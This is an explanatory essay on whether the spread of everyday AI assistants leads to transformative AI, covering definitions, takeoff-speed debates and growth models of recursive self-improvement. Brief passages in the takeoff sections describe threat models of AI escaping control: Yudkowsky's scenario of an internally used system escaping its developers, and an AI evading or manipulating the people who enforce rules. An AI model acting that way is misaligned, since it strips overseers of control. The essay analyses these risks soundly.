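# Does the spread of everyday AI assistants lead to transformative AI?

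## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft letters, search documents and write code when a person asks in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them. Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who study AI disagree about whether the spread of assistants leads to transformative AI. It might help, for instance by funding research. It might transform society by itself, once enough firms have reorganised their work around assistants. Or the decisive advances might come from a few research laboratories that would have made them without a mass market. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "transformative" means.

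### How large a change

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a change in society as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which a system passes by meeting any one of three conditions:

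- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver itself.

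Karnofsky thought that anything passing the detailed test would quite likely fit the rough definition too, though neither strictly implies the other. The difference matters for assistants because the rough definition concerns an effect on society, so something has to spread before it applies, even if that is a medicine or an energy source that AI helped to invent. The detailed test's conditions about science and jobs concern only ability, so a system that its developer never released could meet them. From here on, "transformative AI" refers to the effect on society.

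Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers misread the definition, partly because the phrase "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the size of the change it meant, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The rise that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A footnote adds that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed, although most had yet to appear.

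Other writers also call smaller changes "transformative". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the uses of the word into three grades. Every grade requires practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources of its time. *Narrowly transformative* AI brings such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to war. *Transformative* AI brings it to most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a key sign of it is a general rise in productivity. *Radically transformative* AI, which is what Karnofsky means by transformative AI, also causes change extreme enough to alter the long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

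The answer depends largely on which grade of transformation is meant, so two people can agree on every fact about assistants and still disagree about whether a transformation is under way. An assistant would reach the electricity grade if it raised productivity across most of the economy and firms could no longer do without it. Systems like today's could arguably get there if enough people used them well. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, writing before ChatGPT existed, thought that wider use of existing AI might reach the narrow grade without further technical advances, through surveillance or swarms of armed drones. They left open whether it could also reach the electricity grade. They associated the radical grade with AI that could perform most economically relevant tasks or automate substantial parts of science.

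One grade also does not reliably lead to the next. On their account, the industrial revolution seems to have begun with advances in a single critical technology, steam power, while nuclear weapons did not lead to anything broader, at least not directly. They raise the question of why steam had larger consequences than electricity but do not answer it.

In practice, writers also blur the grades. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, quotes the electricity-grade wording but takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. Its definition requires change to be broad and irreversible, but not extreme. Developers can be clearer about which grade they mean. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), a Reuters report on the share prospectus of the company behind the Claude models, describes a bet that AI will change the world economy more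 profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. That claim fits the top grade, though the company making it also has shares to sell.

### Assistants, frontier systems and diffusion

An everyday assistant is a mass-market AI product, such as a chatbot, voice assistant or coding assistant, that helps people with ordinary tasks. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The same piece of software can be both an everyday assistant and a frontier system.

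Today the same underlying model is often used both in a phone app and inside a research laboratory. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists a chatbot, a coding agent and an agent for office work as Anthropic products powered by the Claude family. Anthropic also uses Claude to build its own software. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) cites the company's figure that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The overlap is incomplete because a developer may hold back its best system for legal or strategic reasons, and a cheap assistant may run on a model well behind the frontier.

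Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including how much people use it and how far they reorganise work around it. If every employee at a firm has a chatbot account but nobody's job has changed, the firm has adopted the technology widely but diffusion is still limited.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages: a capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it; widely used products and workflows incorporate it; and it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. (Language models drafted most of the prose of this RAND report, which its human authors directed and checked.) Forecasts go wrong when they skip from the first stage to the last. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect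 on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. The gaps between stages lasted decades for electricity in American factories and may be much shorter for software.

### How a language model is trained

Most current assistants run on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model in batches. After each batch, an optimisation procedure changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Formally, pretraining lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the text, where xₜ is the token in position t and p is the probability the model gave it. The text comes largely from web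 pages, books and public code, and a developer can pretrain a model without having any customers.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers use post-training to make it follow them more reliably. They train the model on examples of good answers, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

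Release comes after testing, and it can feed back into training. Convergence Analysis lists the stages for language models as gathering and cleaning data, the training run, fine-tuning, a narrow test release, feedback, a wide release and then another round. But a model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, so their conversations don't change its capabilities unless the developer keeps some record of them and trains on it. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chips as training.

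### Three claims

People often fail to distinguish three claims about the spread of assistants. The *causal claim* is that the spread brings more capable AI sooner, or leads to systems that nobody would otherwise have built. The *sufficiency claim* is that the spread is itself transformative, without another major advance in capability, as offices, schools and factories find out what existing systems can do. The *by-product claim* is that research produces better models and these attract users, who contribute little to the next model.

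To compare the causal and by-product claims, suppose that frontier research had gone ahead in a world where no company could sell an assistant to the public. Let T be the date when a system capable of transforming society first exists in the actual world, and T′ the date in the imagined one. T′ − T is large if the causal claim is right, close to zero if the by-product claim is right, and negative if selling assistants held research back. The two claims therefore differ in degree, and a good answer would estimate T′ − T in years.

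Suppose AI capability froze today and diffusion continued for thirty years. The sufficiency claim is true if a transformation still happened. This is far easier to believe of a transformation on the scale of electricity than of one on the scale of the industrial revolution. The sufficiency claim could be true alongside either of the other two claims.

### Four channels and a drag

For the spread of assistants to cause capability there has to be a feedback loop, a chain of effects by which a system's output today becomes an input to its improvement tomorrow. There are four candidates:

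- Revenue: customers pay for assistants, and the developer spends the money on computation to train the next model.
- User data: conversations, ratings and corrections become material for training.
- Research assistance: engineers and scientists at AI companies use assistants to write code and run experiments, so a better assistant speeds up work on its successor.
- Institutional learning: organisations that learn to use today's assistants make the complementary investments, in skills, processes and equipment, that later systems also need. That raises the return on building those systems.

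Unlike the rest, research assistance does not depend on public use. A developer can use its own model before release, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Sarma and colleagues judge that existing systems contribute to their own improvement in limited ways, such as helping with code and experiment design or generating training data. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads a more ambitious goal, "closing the loop" (AI that improves AI), as Anthropic's core business plan. A loop that ran on internal use alone would count in favour of the by-product claim. It would support the causal claim only to the extent that outside customers had funded the tool or their use had improved it.

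Serving users also takes chips and staff that could be used for research. Anthropic describes its computation as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), and reports more customer demand than it can meet. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research is proportional to (xK)^ε, where K is the developer's total computation, x is the share that goes to capability research, and the elasticity ε is the percentage change in pace from a one per cent change in xK. In the paper's scenario, capability research gets 50 per cent of the computation, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent, and ε is one half. Moving the customers' share to capability research would raise x to 95 per cent and multiply the pace by √1.9, or about 1.38.

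That figure overstates the drag. Gan's model is meant to examine who should give up computation for safety research, so it assumes that K grows on a fixed schedule whoever uses the chips. Customers in the model therefore use computation without paying for it. If their payments are included, the same formula implies that research would keep its pace without customers if 0.95K′ = 0.50K, where K′ is the computation the developer could still afford. The break-even loss is about 47 per cent of the developer's chips, and customers speed research on balance if losing them would reduce its chips by more than that. This result doesn't depend on ε, but the shares are a scenario's assumptions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. If all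 the rest counted as research, the break-even loss would also be about 27 per cent. Neither calculation covers staff.

### Evidence that would separate the claims

The answer depends most on what would have happened without the mass market, which nobody can observe. For some channels, experiments can approximate it reasonably well. A developer can train one version of a model with user data and another without, then compare them. An experimenter can give an assistant to some AI researchers and withhold it from others, although speeding up individual programmers does not necessarily speed up a laboratory. The effect of revenue is harder to estimate, because a company's accounts show who paid for its chips but not whether investors, a richer parent company or a government would have paid if customers had not.

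Checking whether capability or adoption rose first can mislead, though it looks like a simpler test. Capability rising first is not decisive evidence for the by-product claim, because developers buy computing capacity in advance, 12 to 18 months ahead in Anthropic's case according to Tom's Hardware, and may be spending for customers they expect but do not yet have. Adoption rising first is not decisive evidence against the claim either, because steady research progress would produce wide adoption followed by better models even if the adoption contributed nothing.

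The best tests of the sufficiency claim are cases where capability does not improve. If firms that keep using the same model continue to become more productive for years as they reorganise, diffusion has an effect of its own. If the gains stop soon after adoption and resume only when a better model comes out, most of the effect comes from capability.

Developers already hold some of the most useful evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how much computation a company uses for each stage of training, for evaluation and experiments, for running models internally and for serving outside users. A shift towards internal use could indicate that AI is taking over more of the research, while proportional growth in both internal and outside use may only mean that the company is getting bigger. The paper rates the measurement as moderately to highly feasible, since companies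 probably track computation closely to control costs. Outsiders can only roughly estimate the split from spending.

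## Arguments for a gradual path and for a direct one

Most of the best-known arguments about how transformative AI would arrive are older than ChatGPT. They are mainly about whether capability would increase smoothly or suddenly, and seldom cover whether ordinary customers would play any part. To apply these arguments to assistants, it helps to separate three properties of a path. A path is *gradual* if each system is only a little more capable than the one before, *slow* if the whole change takes many years, and *use-driven* if the public's use of earlier systems helps to produce later ones.

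A gradual path can be quick. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to 100 per cent. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task) arrives by 2100, he put the chance at about 25 per cent for less than a year, 50 per cent for less than three years and 80 per cent for less than ten. This doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains that early systems speed up AI research a little and later ones do most of it, so the last stages pass much faster than the first.

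Capability could also grow gradually without public use driving it. Suppose that dC/dt = aC + bU, where C is capability, U is the extent of public use, which rises smoothly with C, a represents what research achieves without customers, and b represents what public use adds. If b is zero, capability still grows smoothly, as C(0)eᵃᵗ, and public use rises with it. An argument that capability will grow continuously therefore supports the claim that public use leads to transformative AI only if it also includes a reason to think b is above zero.

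### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to replace the picture of a single machine that rewrites itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI as a growing stock of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translation or image recognition. His central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

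- Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- Therefore advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

AI research includes developing new services. A collection of services that could produce any further service somebody needs would be general, even if every component were narrow. Drexler called such a collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of "general" in AGI.

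The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler adopts as a hypothesis. Someone who doubts that AI can automate every task will not be persuaded. At the time, he could cite only narrow research automation, namely programs that searched for better network designs or training settings within limits that people had set. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas.

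Drexler's expectations about the form of the technology have had mixed success. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, which looks less like a collection of specialised services than Drexler's examples did. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler conceded that language models had diverged far from anything he anticipated, but he still thought his abstract account of how developers produce and organise AI fitted quite well.

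Customers have a limited role in the model. Drexler separates applications from basic technology, by which he means algorithms, network designs and training methods. Deployed applications, he writes, "stand outside the inner loop of basic-technology improvement." Users do help improve the applications themselves. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, can pool millions of miles of experience a day, and he thinks such pooling can be a decisive advantage. So the model predicts that b is large for the quality of a particular product and small for the methods that improve all products. The distinction is less clear for language models, because the model behind a chatbot is also the base for many other products, and a correction that a developer collects for one product may improve the others.

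In the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler argued that AI services were the short path to superintelligence, with agents as one kind of product along the way.

### Weaker systems first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most influential argument for a gradual path in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from modest effects to overwhelming ones. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later answered the essay passage by passage in a chat log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which also records a debate between them.

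Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since that is easier. The slightly worse AI would raise economic growth and military strength almost as much, so the world will already be changing radically when the incredibly capable one arrives. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

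An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year (2^¼ − 1 ≈ 0.19). At 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow takeoff" would therefore mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of it as AI having a larger impact sooner. He pointed out that the impact comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later in calendar time.

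He mainly objects to the premise that a slightly worse system has nearly the same effect, because a precursor can contain most of the technology and have almost none of the impact. He noted that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. Over 10,000 generations, k = 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, while k = 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. If AI research has a threshold of this kind, a system just below it could be a poor guide to one just above.

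Christiano had considered a similar objection, that humans and chimpanzees affect the world differently despite having similar brains. He answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will build for usefulness from the start and so will find useful designs early. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce many skills at once.

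The chain reaction shows that smooth inputs can produce an abrupt result, but not that AI research is near such a threshold. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Paid assistants have improved gradually over several years, which fits Christiano's expectation that weaker but still valuable systems come first. His expectation that such systems transform the world has not yet been confirmed, since output has not come close to doubling in four years. The gradual improvement does not refute Yudkowsky's view. He said in 2021 that there would always be earlier systems that seemed, in hindsight, to be precursors of the final one, and he named GPT-3 as a candidate. His view is hard to test against steadily improving products because almost any series of them is compatible with a later jump.

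Even if Christiano is right, his argument shows only that weaker AI would come before stronger AI, not that it would cause it. He comes closest to giving customers a role when he discusses investment. If someone could raise a sum X to train an AI able to take over the world, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half of X six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and collecting the profits in between. He uses this to show that the weaker system would exist. It would support the causal claim only if those profits, or the hope of them, pay for the stronger system.

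### Tools and the people who use them

Users have a larger role in the economist Robin Hanson's argument in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's capability through self-improvement.) Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that privately improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another, and emerges when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

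Hanson observed that sets of tools sometimes improve one another quickly, but that these bursts usually run out, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. To be effective, most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate "from a large community of tool builders and users." A closed team lacks that community, so it is unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

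As evidence, Hanson cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Few groups have had such a lead in such a general technology. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because they would still have lacked the many small improvements behind it.

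This argument gives the most direct gradualist reason to put b above zero. It seems to fit chatbots well, since people keep finding uses and faults that no developer thought of. But Engelbart's is a single case, and there may be another explanation for it, which is that the team needed money more than users. Hanson's community also includes builders, who can learn from one another's papers and code without a mass market. And an AI company whose engineers work with its own models every day has many demanding users before it has any customers. His premise makes success unlikely for a small, isolated group, but it counts for much less against a large company that uses its models internally and gets a steady flow of ideas from outside.

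Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case lacked the decisive factor, which he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Better software helped Engelbart's programmers but did not change their brains.

### A sudden gain inside one project

Yudkowsky bases his own argument on the history of what he calls optimisation, the search for designs that work. Natural selection shaped animals, and human brains produced technology. In both cases the products improved while the process that improved them stayed almost unchanged. Exceptions such as sexual reproduction and science changed the process slightly, and he thinks they began new epochs. An AI able to redesign itself down to its machine code could change the whole process. If it were capable enough to get better at making improvements, he concludes, its progress over time would follow a curve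 unlike any before it.

The inference also depends on the premise that improvements get harder to find more slowly than the AI gets better at finding them. Yudkowsky supported this premise by pointing to human evolution, in which selection of roughly constant strength produced humans from earlier hominids without seeming to need exponentially more time for each step. He described all this as reasoning by analogy, which could support qualitative predictions at best, and said he had further grounds that he had not yet published.

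Hanson argued from economic history that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar order of magnitude, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking implied that the first should have had a much larger effect than the others. He said that writing appeared at about the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. He added that being able to change one's own workings does not necessarily bring the wisdom to change them usefully. Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had read too much into his claims, and replied that farming could still have affected the process indirectly, by feeding more people and eventually supporting cities, where writing began.

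Such long-run history can't settle the question about diminishing returns, and formal feedback models are a more exact way to address it. Today, a developer trains each new AI model separately, with some help from the existing one. This is closer to Drexler's automated research than to Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a program editing its own code.

By 2021 one of Yudkowsky's scenarios also involved a company, DeepMind, using an AI internally to help build smaller AIs. In the scenario, the next generation is substantially better at rebuilding AI systems, the excited developers give it ten times the computing power, and it becomes general enough to escape their control. He offered this as one possibility among many, but he expected the decisive system to be a research prototype from a deliberate AGI project, much more advanced than anything on sale at the time.

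Such a path is direct in that the decisive system is not sold to a mass market first, though other products may be. Yudkowsky allowed that a company might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months beforehand, and thought this would not change the outcome. But in his scenario somebody must pay for ten times the computing power. If that money comes from customers of earlier products, a jump inside one laboratory is compatible with the causal claim.

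### Diffusion as the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the limiting factor lies outside the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, and they reject the idea of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for a talk at Harvard, summarises their view that the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative.

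Like Sarma and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor place several stages between a capability and its effects: method, product, adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. Language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals who create simple apps with AI are early adopters, and extreme personalisation would be an adaptation. He adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. The later stages move only as fast as people and institutions change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation to take decades, however quickly methods improve.

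They also argue that the need for real-world use limits capability itself. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because losing does no harm, but a driving or medical system cannot make mistakes so freely, and much of the knowledge such work requires is unwritten. Developers therefore have to release a system cautiously, learn from its failures and extend its duties step by step. If that is right, capability in consequential jobs is use-driven, and b is above zero for reasons unrelated to revenue.

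This is a reason to expect learning from real use, but not necessarily from mass use. A developer can run its own fleet of test cars, place a model with a few hospitals or pay professionals to set it realistic tasks. Hundreds of millions of customers might speed up learning by reporting rare failures, or they might mostly repeat the same requests. The argument is also stronger for driving and medicine than for AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers and a failed one usually wastes only time and computing power. Davidson relied on a similar difference when he predicted that AI would automate AI research before the wider economy.

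*AI is Not Normal Technology* reconstructs Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument as a leap from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. The critic replies that the effects may well arrive gradually at first. This is a fair warning, because the early part of an accelerating curve can look like the early part of a slow one. But the reconstruction leaves out the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, beyond a slow start, for why products, habits and laws take time. A critic has to show that AI removes those reasons.

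The companion guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, linked in the paper's September 2025 update, restates the thesis as a claim about a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. On this view, benefits and harms appear when AI is deployed, so people have many points at which to intervene.

### Whether capable AI could arrange its own deployment

One reply is that sufficiently capable AI would speed up its own deployment. Deployment is slow because people have to connect a system to existing software, redesign jobs, train staff and obtain permission. An AI that could do most tasks could do many of these, so adoption should speed up as capability grows. Christiano took a moderate version of this view in 2018, arguing that AI at the time was slow to deploy, powerful AI would be fast to deploy, and systems in between would take an intermediate time.

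Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Yudkowsky thinks that regulation and institutional inertia hold technology back, so his view offers little support for expecting rapid commercial adoption. He wrote that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if the vaccine must still wait for approval, and that cheap construction by robots would meet the same legal barriers as construction by people. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI could bypass bureaucracy altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from much the same premise about delay that transformation will be slow, while Yudkowsky concludes that it will happen without widespread economic adoption.

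The reply works for some sources of delay but not others. An assistant that can read a firm's records, write the connecting software and teach the staff would reduce the complementary investment that adoption needs. It would not shorten a two-year clinical trial or remove the need for a licence. The full conclusion therefore holds only if governments relax their rules or the AI escapes human control by manipulating or evading the people who enforce them. Where the reply holds, it weakens the channel of institutional learning, because organisations that had spent years adapting to assistants would have little advantage over those that had waited for a system that could do the adapting for them.

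### Releasing early and releasing nothing

OpenAI has released a series of increasingly capable systems, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules. He said it also lets the company learn about safety from systems in use while the stakes are fairly low. Altman also thought that AGI arriving sooner was more likely to mean a slow takeoff, because fewer idle chips would be available for a sudden jump.

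Outside writers tried to state the strongest version of this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They divide it into three claims: that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it. They found the case stronger than they had expected. The view treats release as a way to prepare society and improve safety. None of the three claims implies that OpenAI needs public use to make its next model more capable, so the release policy would make sense even if the by-product claim were true. A company that sells assistants also has commercial reasons to release them.

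Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, began with a plan to build a safe superintelligence directly, as its only goal and product, and to sell nothing before then. The founders argued that product cycles and commercial pressure distract researchers and compromise safety, so a laboratory with patient investors would do better to avoid both. The plan depends on investors funding the company for long enough, and on the research not needing anything that only customers can supply.

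In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever defended the assumption about money. His company had raised about $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, but he said the gap in research resources was smaller than it looked because the rivals devoted much of their computing power to serving users and much of their staff's effort to product features. Sutskever had an interest in stressing this drag from serving customers, but he did not claim that customers' payments failed to cover it.

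Sutskever was less firm about releasing nothing. When Patel asked whether the direct plan still stood, he answered "maybe". He said it might change because the research could take a long time and because there was great value in having powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it. Even on the direct plan, he said, the company would release its system gradually. He imagined the system as something like a very able teenager who learns each job after deployment, through continual learning, rather than a finished mind that already knows every job. Under that plan, a laboratory could build the learner without a mass market, but the learner would acquire much of its economically useful skill from the people it worked for.

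## What growth models say about feedback from use to capability

Analysts can use economists' growth models to estimate a number for AI similar to the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. They can also use them to separate feedback through customers from feedback through research alone, a distinction that is rare in the older arguments.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build such a model in stages. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means AI that helps to improve AI, but some people use it for slight help and others only for full automation. The economists therefore ask a narrower question, which is whether AI progress would keep speeding up if every outside input, such as the number of human researchers, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

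### Ideas that get harder to find

In the first stage, AI does not contribute to the research. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given capability, so A doubles when the computation needed halves. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold each year.

If L is the amount of research labour and Ȧ is the yearly increase in A, a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 gives

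Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With L fixed, the growth rate Ȧ/A is proportional to A^(−β). If β is one half, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples.

The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, written ε(Ȧ,A), is 1 − β in this equation. Progress slows if this elasticity is below one, stays exponential if it is exactly one, and accelerates if it is above one. Economists have found values well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research effort. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below one when AI does none of the research.

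### AI that helps to find them

In the second stage, capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training computation T (which is not a date here, as it was in the earlier comparison). More capable AI also speeds up the search for better algorithms, so there is now a loop from A to C and back to Ȧ. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If algorithms that are 1 per cent better raise capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the yearly improvement, the loop contributes 0.6. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

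ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) > 1

With ε(Ȧ,A) at 0.5, a contribution of 0.6 would be enough for progress to keep accelerating while people still did part of the research. Full automation would not guarantee this, because ideas might be getting harder to find too quickly.

The elasticities can also fall over time. AI that writes code well but chooses experiments badly still depends on human judgement, and a thousand good AI researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that limited computing power or data may slow software progress.

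Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derived a rule for such bottlenecks. He assumed that a laboratory divides its research budget between machines and people, and that strength in one task cannot fully make up for weakness in another. The percentage gain in research speed then equals the percentage improvement in the machines multiplied by their share of research spending. If machines take a fifth of the budget, making them 10 per cent better speeds up research by about 2 per cent. Their share falls as they improve at tasks they already do, because more money goes to tasks that only people can do. It rises when machines take over new tasks. So if a coding assistant gets better only at coding, each improvement helps research less than the one before.

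### Output that pays for computation

Customers enter the model in its economic stage. Let Y be economic output. More capable AI raises Y, which pays for computation to train models (T), run experiments (E) and run AI researchers (K). Economic activity also generates data (D). Progress then sustains its own acceleration if three terms add up to more than one:

- Research loop: ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
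- Training and data loop: ε(Y,C) · [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]. More capable AI raises output, which brings more training computation and data, and these raise capability directly.
- Experiment loop: ε(C,A) · ε(Y,C) · [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]. The additional output pays for experiments and AI researchers, which produce better algorithms and so more capable AI.

This is the paper's equation 4. When ideas get harder to find only slowly, the divisor 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) is small, so the same amount of help from AI has a larger effect. The equation holds when ε(Ȧ,A) is below one, and it assumes that chip spending and data collection rise in proportion to output.

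Both economic loops contain ε(Y,C), the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. If ε(Y,C) is zero, only the research loop remains, and it can run entirely inside a laboratory. In effect, the by-product claim is that the economic loops are weak, but the causal claim requires them to be strong enough to matter. Revenue and user data are part of these loops. Institutional learning would raise ε(Y,C), because an organisation that knows how to use AI gets more from each improvement.

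Y can be a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. If Y is revenue, the loop describes a company that earns more as its models improve and spends the money on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider such effects "self-evidently already occurring" and note that they could speed up capability growth before AI has any large effect on the wider economy.

### Numbers for the research loop

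To measure capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. They define C as e raised to the power of the index, so each additional point multiplies C by the same factor. They also combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity, research effort R. The strength of the research loop is then

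(return to research) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A)

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1 (ln 3 / ln 3). The elasticity of capability to efficiency, ε(C,A), is about 6.5. This estimate is based on how index scores rise with training computation, where ten times as much computation adds about 15 points (6.5 × ln 10).

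The remaining number, ε(R,C), is how much one more index point adds to research effort. The loop's strength reaches one when ε(R,C) is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A developer would therefore cross this threshold if adopting a model one point better made its research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

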